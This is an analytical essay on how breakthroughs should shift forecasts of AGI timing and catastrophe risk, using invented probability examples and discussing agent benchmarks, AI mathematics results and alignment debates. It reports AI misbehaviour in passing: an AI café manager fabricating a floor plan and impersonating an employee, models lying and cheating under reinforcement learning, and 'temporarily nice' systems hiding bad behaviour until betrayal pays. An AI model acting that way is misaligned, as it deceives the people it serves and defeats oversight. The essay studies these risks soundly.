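With a 1% error rate, an agent has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps and almost no chance of finishing 1,000. By the same formula, steady progress can seem sudden. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 90%, and people start to rely on an agent that used to annoy them.

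Steady progress explains only part of Karpathy's reversal, however. If the error rate halves every four months, in line with the growth of time horizons, two months would lower it from 1% to about 0.7% and raise the chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to 49%. That may make delegating quicker than doing the work oneself, but if a ten-year wait had been justified in October, two months of such progress couldn't have eliminated it. The October forecast must have assumed that agents lacked something they turned out not to need, at least for programming.

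Overcoming this blocker is weaker evidence for scaling than supporters of scaling may think. The following example uses invented numbers for a forecaster who initially favoured the view that one or two ideas were missing.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of useful coding agents by the end of 2025 without a new idea | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling is enough | 30% | 50% | 47% |
| One or two ideas | 50% | 30% | 47% |
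| Many ideas | 20% | 10% | 6% |

The third hypothesis loses most of its support. The first had been less likely than the second and is now equally likely. It rises no further because someone can believe that AGI needs continual learning without believing that every programming job does. Forecasters who had said that even useful agents would need the missing idea should have changed their views the most.

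Continual learning could yet be solved in the same way. The newsletter Interconnects replied to Patel that continual learning is a systems problem, because a model given well-organised information about its past work can adapt by reading it. The reply predicted better handling of such information in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. Notes can record that a client hates long emails, but it is less clear whether they can replace practice at a skill that people struggle to put into words.

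### Success where answers can be checked

The strongest reply to the scaling argument is that coding was a special case. A computer can test whether code runs, so developers can automatically reward a model across millions of attempts. Wiblin adds that AI companies had made coding their top priority, partly because programmers are expensive.

LeCun's formula assumes every mistake is final, but Redwood Research found that on easily checked software, an agent can use tests to repair its own mistakes. If it catches most of them, only the mistakes it misses count. The table assumes a mistake on 1% of steps.

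| Share of mistakes the agent catches and repairs | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

So the same model, with the same error rate, could finish nine in ten very long projects when tests catch nearly all its mistakes, but fewer than one in a hundred when it detects only half of them. This would explain why Greenblatt found agents doing months of programming but making poor choices elsewhere. On one AI research task, improving something experts had already refined, his agents made at most a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at deciding which ideas to pursue.

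The first two hypotheses differ on how far this training carries over to other work. According to 80,000 Hours, the arrival of reasoning models raised hopes that practice on mathematics and code would improve performance in messier fields, but those hopes faded during 2025. Wiblin thinks outsiders still have very little idea how large the effect is. Greenblatt's impression is that good judgement transfers poorly between fields and comes mostly from initial training. He thinks initial training improves perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If he is right, scaling could still be enough, but it would take longer than the coding results suggest.

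### Shops, cafés and vending machines

Business is a good test of the missing abilities because a manager has to decide what matters and may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. In several trials that Wiblin reviewed in July 2026, results got worse as the work became more realistic.

On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, AI answers beat human ones about 40% of the time in September 2025. By the following July, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though these graders were AI systems and may have favored the AI answers. On AA-Briefcase, which is made up of tasks from a month of messy office work, the same model fully completed only about 3% of the tasks.

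Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. In the year to July, the best models' final balance rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000. The benchmark's creators think a good human player would make over $60,000, which AI would reach in about nine months if the balance kept growing tenfold a year. But the winning strategy is peculiar, and some newer models scored worse because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically, so the score is a poor measure of business sense.

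Andon Labs went further and put AI in charge of real businesses. An AI manager called Mona opened a café in Stockholm, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for outdoor seating. But it invented the floor plan in that application, tried to get an alcohol licence by impersonating an employee, and ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. The café sold $10,378 worth of food and drink, but after two months its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. In San Francisco, another AI manager ran a shop for about three months, handling daily operations fairly well but doing almost no strategic planning. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent.

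Wiblin had expected better results, so he reasonably counted these as evidence for a later AGI. They do less to separate the three hypotheses, because all three allow for an AI that manages a café badly in mid-2026. New cafés run by people often fail too, and nobody gave a human manager the same premises and $18,000 for comparison. The rate of improvement would be much more informative. Wiblin says nobody has a good way to measure whether AI is improving faster at messy work or at clean work, and he considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting.

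### A test stated in advance

Before the results of autumn 2026, Wiblin also set out what would change his mind about mathematics. The OpenAI model's geometry result in May had disproved a widely believed conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. According to Wiblin, the model listed the possible ways to attack the conjecture, tried them one by one, and persisted with the last. The ingredients of the disproof were already in the mathematical literature. He called this impressive but unclear as evidence about AGI, since he expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics anyway.

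He said he would revise his expectations if the models' written reasoning began to show big flashes of insight that suddenly reframe the whole problem. Developers don't directly reward such flashes, so these insights might be a sign of deeper understanding that would carry over to economics, chemistry or AI research.

Much stronger results soon followed. In September OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October the company released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that for a large class of optimisation problems, doing slightly better than a standard approximation is as hard as finding the exact answer. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics.

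The Unique Games proof comes closest to passing Wiblin's test. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read it the night it came out. In messages that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the two she named for comparison. A code here is a way of writing information with so much redundancy that someone who reads only a few symbols can detect errors. She also found the paper almost unreadable without AI help and suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

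Other October results also look original. One resolves a question that Scott Aaronson helped pose in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected. Another speeds up matrix multiplication using a completely different approach from those behind earlier records. But some results confirmed what experts already believed and were close to proving. Three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

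The new code meets half of Wiblin's test. If Moshkovitz is right, the model did more than combine published ingredients, which is a clear advance since May. But Wiblin asked about the reasoning, and a finished proof doesn't show how its author found it. A model could reach a strange construction through sudden insight or by trying thousands of variations and keeping the one that worked. The work on the Riemann hypothesis is even harder to judge, because a mathematician worked on it with Claude.

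The length of a proof also doesn't show whether it required a breakthrough. The first computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines, which suggests laborious work rather than a new idea. But Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, so most of the original length wasn't essential to the argument.

Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Suppose Wiblin gave a 30% chance that models were developing a general kind of insight, and otherwise thought they were only getting better at search. With hundreds of results to choose from, the chance of finding at least one bizarre construction might be 90% if models were developing insight and 45% if they were only getting better at search. That likelihood ratio of 2 would raise his 30% to 46%. The chance of finding unmistakable flashes of insight in the reasoning might be 40% in the first case and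 5% in the second. That ratio of 8 would raise his original 30% to 77%.

A computer can check a proof line by line, so none of this is direct evidence about loosely defined work. Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that automating proof would automate only part of mathematics. He sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a training method works.

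Cindy Wu, one of Patel's readers, objected that somebody must first turn a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat, which she considers most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied with examples of measures that would suit any method, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also noted that the transformer was built for translation but worked on images too. Patel seems right that AI companies have enough good measures to speed up much of their research. Wu's objection still applies to skills such as running a café, where the only trustworthy measure may be the bank balance a year later.

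Well-informed people still disagree after seeing the autumn's results. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He also makes a testable prediction that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam. Success would be stronger evidence that AI can learn from few examples if the AI had not practised each game beforehand.

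### Hypotheses nobody had listed

All these calculations share a weakness because Bayes' rule can only move probability between hypotheses that someone has thought of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. This is reliable only if they have considered the true theory, but Stanford found that leading nineteenth-century biologists repeatedly failed to think of the theories of heredity that later replaced their own.

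In a closely related case from nuclear physics, Fermi's group fired neutrons at uranium in 1934 and concluded that they had probably made heavier elements. For four years, researchers used each new measurement to work out which heavy elements these were. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone took this seriously. After Hahn and Strassmann found fission, the old measurements became evidence for it.

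This problem also affects the three hypotheses about AGI, even though they cover every possible number of missing ideas (zero, one or two, or more). A forecaster estimates likelihoods by imagining how each hypothesis might come true. Suppose the forecaster in the earlier table had imagined only one version of "one or two ideas", in which agents remain unreliable until the new idea arrives. Someone then suggests a version in which present methods master everything a computer can check and the new idea is needed only for the rest. Useful coding agents are much more likely on that version, so the likelihood for the whole hypothesis might rise from 30% to 45%. The final probabilities would then change from 47% for scaling, 47% for one or two ideas and 6% for many to 38%, 57% and 5%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

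*Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), by the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, argues that noticing a new possibility should sometimes change the relative odds of the old ones, contrary to some theorists' proposal that it should take probability from them in proportion. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you suspect an affair. Then someone points out that the two may be planning your birthday party. That would also explain what you saw, so it should weaken your belief in an affair much more than your belief that they are just good friends.

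Patel's revision is partly of this kind. Many people had assumed that if AGI needed another idea, human researchers would have to find it, perhaps after five or ten years. Splitting that hypothesis by whether people or AI will find the idea can bring the expected date much closer, even if the idea is just as necessary. In 1965, I. J. Good described machines designing better machines, so the possibility was not new, but a forecaster who has never given it a probability is in much the same position as one who has never heard of it.

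Forecasters can leave room for versions they haven't imagined, but they can't say how likely the evidence would be if one of them were true. Suppose the forecaster in the table reserves 10 of the 50 points given to "one or two ideas" for such versions. The final probability that scaling is enough would be 52% if those versions made useful coding agents impossible, 38% if they made them certain, and somewhere in between otherwise. More careful arithmetic won't narrow that range. For that, somebody has to think of the missing version, as Noddack did with uranium, and other people have to take it seriously.

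## How should a breakthrough change estimates of the risk from AI?

A new method can change how dangerous AGI will be as well as when it arrives. Someone who now expects AGI sooner therefore still has to work out whether the risk has gone up or down.

### Dates and dangers

Let "catastrophe" mean that AI kills most people or permanently takes control away from them. The total risk adds up every combination of date and method:

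total risk = sum of (chance that AGI arrives at that date by that method) × (chance of catastrophe if it does)

Suppose a forecaster expects AGI to come from an existing method, and thinks it would be more dangerous if it arrived before 2036 because people would have less time to prepare. A breakthrough then produces a new method that makes an early arrival much more likely. The table uses invented numbers for two versions of this method.

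| AGI arrives | Before the breakthrough | After, if the new method is safer | After, if the new method is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035, old method | 20% × 30% = 6% | 10% × 30% = 3% | 10% × 30% = 3% |
| By 2035, new method | | 40% × 15% = 6% | 40% × 40% = 16% |
| 2036 to 2100, old method | 60% × 20% = 12% | 10% × 20% = 2% | 10% × 20% = 2% |
| 2036 to 2100, new method | | 25% × 10% = 2.5% | 25% × 30% = 7.5% |
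| Total risk by 2100 | 18% | 13.5% | 28.5% |

The chance of AGI by 2035 rises from 20% to 50% in both versions, but the total risk falls in one and rises in the other. If the new method were exactly as dangerous as the old one, the total risk would be 22%, so the earlier dates alone add only four points. The new method would have to be about a quarter less dangerous than the old one to offset that increase.

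A discovery can also make us expect AGI later and still raise the estimated risk. Suppose researchers find that the old method will never produce AGI and that only the more dangerous one will. The chance of AGI by 2035 might fall to 10%, with a 60% chance that it arrives later in the century. The total risk would be 10% × 40% + 60% × 30% = 22%, up from 18%.

News of a breakthrough is mostly evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. The chance of catastrophe is much harder to learn about, and the forecasters with the best short-term records in the 2022 tournament didn't agree on it. Carlsmith's point about predictable worry also applies, since a model that arrives when people expected it is a poor reason to become much more worried.

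### The case that deep learning raised the risk

Nobody writes down the goals of a neural network, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, while the system is weak and people are watching. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that developers have no general way to put a particular goal into a network, or to look inside and confirm that it is there. He would settle for a system that isn't almost certain to kill everyone, but he thinks present techniques are not on course to provide even that.

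The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has long compared training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children. People now understand this but still use contraceptives. An AI could likewise understand what its makers intended without wanting it.

Quintin Pope, a safety researcher who in 2023 put the chance of doom at around 5%, thinks evolution is a bad comparison for AI training. Evolution could only shape the genes that build a brain, whereas developers train the network itself and choose what it learns from. Pope thinks humans suddenly leapt ahead of other animals because culture let each generation keep what the last one had learned. Pessimists expect AI to make a similar leap, but Pope argues that AI training has no similar bottleneck to remove.

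If Pope is right, AI should keep improving fairly gradually, as it mostly has so far, and developers can find faults in weak systems before they build strong ones. That is an advantage, but only for faults that weak systems reveal. A system that behaves well only because it can't yet get away with misbehaving would pass every test until it could.

### Did language models refute the old arguments?

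In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined asking a wish-granting device to get your mother out of a burning building. The device moves her away from the building, as you asked, but doesn't keep her alive and well. In 2017 Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar point with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. By 2023 anyone could describe such a situation to GPT-4 and get a sensible answer.

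Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thinks MIRI should have changed its mind at least a little. He separates three things an AI might do with human values:

- It might understand them.
- It might let people specify them, by rating any outcome openly and about as well as an ordinary person would.
- It might care about them.

An AI that understands people could still lie or stay silent, so understanding alone doesn't solve the problem of specifying human values. Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand people, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. But he quotes Soares writing in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". GPT-4 does this fairly well when someone asks it a moral question.

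Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty was getting an AI's predictions about people to control what a powerful system tries to do, and that the story was never about an AI that predicts people badly. Soares has said that most of the problem is pointing such a system at anything at all, rather than choosing the target. Another defender of MIRI's view recalled predicting, about a year before GPT-4, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions, so GPT-4 gave that person no reason to change their view. But Barnett's comparison starts in 2007, and someone who was unsurprised in 2023 may already have changed their mind when GPT-3 came out.

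Some readers thought that one side used "human values" to mean what people say when asked, while the other meant what people would conclude after ideal reflection. GPT-4 can help only with the first meaning. Barnett answers that the 2007 essay was about the judgements "you would make", and that avoiding extinction doesn't require ideal values.

Barnett seems mostly right about the history. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to have such good language skills before it could match people at general science, and that this changed some of their models. The order matters because researchers can use a system that understands plain instructions in their safety work before AGI exists.

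How much a breakthrough should lower someone's estimate of the risk depends on which step they were worried about. Suppose a good outcome requires people to specify human values and the AI to care about them, and that GPT-4 cut the chance of failing at specification from 50% to 10%. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI won't care should lower their estimate of the total risk from 70% to 46%. Someone who puts that chance at 95% should lower theirs only from 97.5% to 95.5%. Barnett can therefore be right about specification while Yudkowsky is right to barely change his estimate.

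Barnett says in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that GPT-4's good behaviour is also evidence that it cares about acting ethically. GPT-4 could be faking its ethics, but he finds it simpler to suppose that good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations, as it usually does in a person. He admits this doesn't settle what smarter systems will do.

### Niceness by imitation

According to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, puts the chance of doom at 90%. Yet he largely agrees with Barnett about the language models of 2023. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he explains that initial training turns what a model reads into what it does. People who are being nice in ordinary text are seldom preparing a betrayal, so a model that imitates them is seldom preparing one either.

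Later training can change this. Suppose that after initial training 45% of a model's behaviour is sincerely nice, 5% is nice only until betrayal would benefit the model, and 50% is rude or incoherent. Human raters can see rudeness and incoherence, so training on their ratings removes both. They can't tell sincere niceness from temporary niceness, so the two grow in proportion, to 90% and 10%. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating, and Byrnes expects it to increase the share of behaviour that is only temporarily nice.

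Reinforcement learning may still account for only a small share of models' capabilities. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, gives a made-up example in which initial training by imitation raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it from 0.1% to 90%. Imitation doubles the chance about 322 times, while reinforcement learning doubles it only about 10 times. A reader objected that a model's goals take very little information to describe, so a small change could still make the model ruthless. Byrnes broadly agreed. He also sees it as a bad sign that so little reinforcement learning has already made models lie and cheat in pursuit of their tasks.

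As Ord told Wiblin, being able to read a model's reasoning was an unexpected advantage for safety, but that reasoning has become less reliable for oversight.

Deep learning has no single effect on the risk. All large networks are hard to inspect, but only some of them learn by imitating people. In 2017 the most impressive system was AlphaGo Zero, which used no human examples and was trained only to win. A forecaster who expected AGI to come from similar systems should have lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe when language models overtook those systems. A forecaster who expected AGI to be a program with readable, hand-written goals had less reason to do so. The growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 has given both a reason to raise their estimates again, though not necessarily to their earlier levels.

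### Byrnes's abrupt new method

In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never reach AGI. He expects AGI to come from a method that learns more like the brain does, which nobody has invented yet, and he fears that method most.

Byrnes's evidence that such a method exists is the brain. Its design is compact enough to fit in the human genome and evolved on the savannah, yet people have used it, without any redesign, to develop farming, computers and rockets. From his reading of what the brain computes, Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system. That training would take about a thousandth of the computing power developers were using to train language models in 2022.

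Byrnes also expects very little warning. Language models became useful quickly because they could copy what people already knew, and he thinks this leaves them stuck near the limits of human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so it would look like a toy for a long time. Once it could work its way up to human understanding, the same process would carry it further. He thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research and no more than about two calendar years. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the same step takes millions of person-years of research, most of it done by AI.

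If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and governments that watch large data centres would learn little. Much of the safety work on language models would also lose its value:

- The system would not imitate text, so it would have no inherited niceness to preserve.
- Its goals would come from a reward function, a piece of code that scores its behaviour. An instruction that leaves something out would again be dangerous, as in the story of the burning building.
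- It would keep learning while in use, so a system that passed a safety test could become a different system months later.
- A weaker AI could not easily supervise it by checking a few decisions, because each decision would depend on everything it had learned on the job.

Byrnes still thinks safety is possible. People have compassion, and he suspects that the part of the brain's design that produces it would take only a few dozen or a few hundred lines of code. Researchers can start trying to work out that code now.

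A forecaster can give this possibility partial weight. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive eventually, with an 85% chance that it comes from language models and a 15% chance that it comes from a brain-like method. If the chance of catastrophe is 15% for language models and 80% for the brain-like method, the total risk is about 25%. A laboratory result that is three times as likely if AGI will come from the brain-like method as if it will come from language models raises the brain-like method's chance to 35% and the total risk to about 37%, even if the expected date of AGI stays the same.

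### Would it really be abrupt?

In reply to Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt says he expects people to start with a weak version of any new method and combine it with language models, which would keep progress fairly smooth. He also expects them to run it on huge clusters long before they make it efficient. He thinks somebody would be using a much bigger machine to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

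Greenblatt also doubts that a simple idea has to develop quickly. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they took years of work. He estimates that even with AlphaGo Zero's method, going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that a new method would most likely take over where language models stalled and continue progress at the same rate.

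Byrnes admits that breakthroughs this sudden are rare where there is money to be made, which fits AI Impacts' findings on other technologies. He offered the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved despite a million-dollar prize, as an example of a valuable discovery that can stay hidden. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved it, which counts against his prediction that language models will remain research aids on the level of a search engine. If language models help to invent the next method, their trustworthiness will matter a great deal, even if nothing about their training carries over to it.

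Greenblatt's point about computing power seems right, because companies with enormous data centres would surely try a promising method at full scale. This would make secret development by a tiny group less likely, but progress might still not be smooth, since a method that had only run on a few chips could suddenly get a hundred thousand.

Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about which safety techniques would still work. Greenblatt expects training on human ratings, tools for inspecting networks, and precautions against untrusted systems to transfer fairly directly. Byrnes's doubts are most convincing about human ratings. Ratings gently reinforce some of a language model's existing habits, but they would have to build a brain-like system's behaviour from scratch, and a system under that much pressure might learn to hide bad behaviour rather than avoid it. His argument applies less to inspection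 tools and precautions, which don't depend on the system having good intentions.

### Planning with broad timelines

Byrnes expects the new method in 5 to 25 years. He says it hardly matters to him when in that range it arrives, because the safety research has to start now either way. Most people's plans depend more on the date, and Ord's essay for Forethought is about how to make such plans.

Ord thinks almost everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of years. Well-informed people from different fields still disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of them understand the matter less well than he or she does. Many of those people have wide distributions. Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years.

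Disagreement is a weaker reason for a wide range when some of those who disagree haven't caught up with the evidence, as seems true of parts of the 2026 expert panel. Even a wide distribution should shift in response to a strong result. But the advice to plan for a range of timelines doesn't depend on Ord's exact numbers. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave a 28% chance of AGI during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have ignored the other 65% of the forecast.

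Ord warns against two ways of misusing uncertainty about AI timelines. One is to pick whichever plausible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date is clear, by which time only crude responses will be left.

Ord wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival than its probability alone would suggest, because that is when they will be least ready. People who already work on AI safety may instead prepare too little for a late one. If AGI takes until 2035, it may come from different companies, under different leaders, by methods that don't exist yet, so work tied to today's details could be wasted. New research fields and organisations take years to produce results but can then grow enormously. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, because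 a book needs about five years to have an effect. But he sees only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

The same reasoning shows when a new forecast should change a plan. Suppose a five-year project is worthless if AGI arrives first, and otherwise does V times as much good as the best short project. It is the better choice as long as

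(1 − chance that AGI arrives within five years) × V > 1

If a breakthrough raises that chance from 20% to 40%, the left side falls from 1.6 to 1.2 when V is 2, and the long project is still better. When V is 1.5, the left side falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and the person should switch. Ord adds that safety work done now is worth more because so few people are doing it, which makes V smaller than it first appears. Even so, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

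Cheap precautions are often worth taking even when the risk is low. If an emergency plan costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of damage, it is worth having once the chance of needing it passes 1%. A breakthrough that raises that chance from 10% to 30% doesn't change the decision, though it may justify a bigger plan. Steps that are hard to reverse, such as leaving a degree or closing a research programme, deserve more caution, particularly while other laboratories are still checking whether the breakthrough is real.

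For people who work on safety or regulation, a change in the likely method of building AGI can matter more than a change in the expected date. For example, a system for monitoring large data centres is useful only if AGI needs large data centres. If the chance that a few chips would be enough rose from 5% to 40%, that system would lose more than a third of its expected value, even if timelines stayed the same.
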